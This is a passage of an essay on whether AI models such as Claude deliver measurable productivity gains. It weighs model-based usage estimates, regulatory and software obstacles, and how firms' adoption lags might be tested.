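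There are two reasons to discount these numbers. They come from a model's estimate of how useful models are rather than from timed trials, and the trials described earlier often found that checking the output took up much of the time saved. Also, workers who make little use of Claude may be using another company's product.

Wan and colleagues identify privacy rules and firms' closed software systems as the main obstacles to further savings, leaving aside work a chatbot can't do, such as physical tasks. A more intelligent model would still need permission to read patients' records and access to a firm's system to enter a claim. If they are right about the obstacles, value will grow as firms and regulators remove them, even if models stop improving. A delay of this kind is compatible with the view that intelligence isn't enough.

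If the lag is real, gains should appear first where a firm has little else to change, as they did at eBay when the translations improved. For extraction, this would be an office that already has the documents, permission to process them and a database to store the records. If such offices adopt the models of late 2026 and still produce no more and spend no less after a year or two, delay will no longer be a convincing explanation for the lack of gains.
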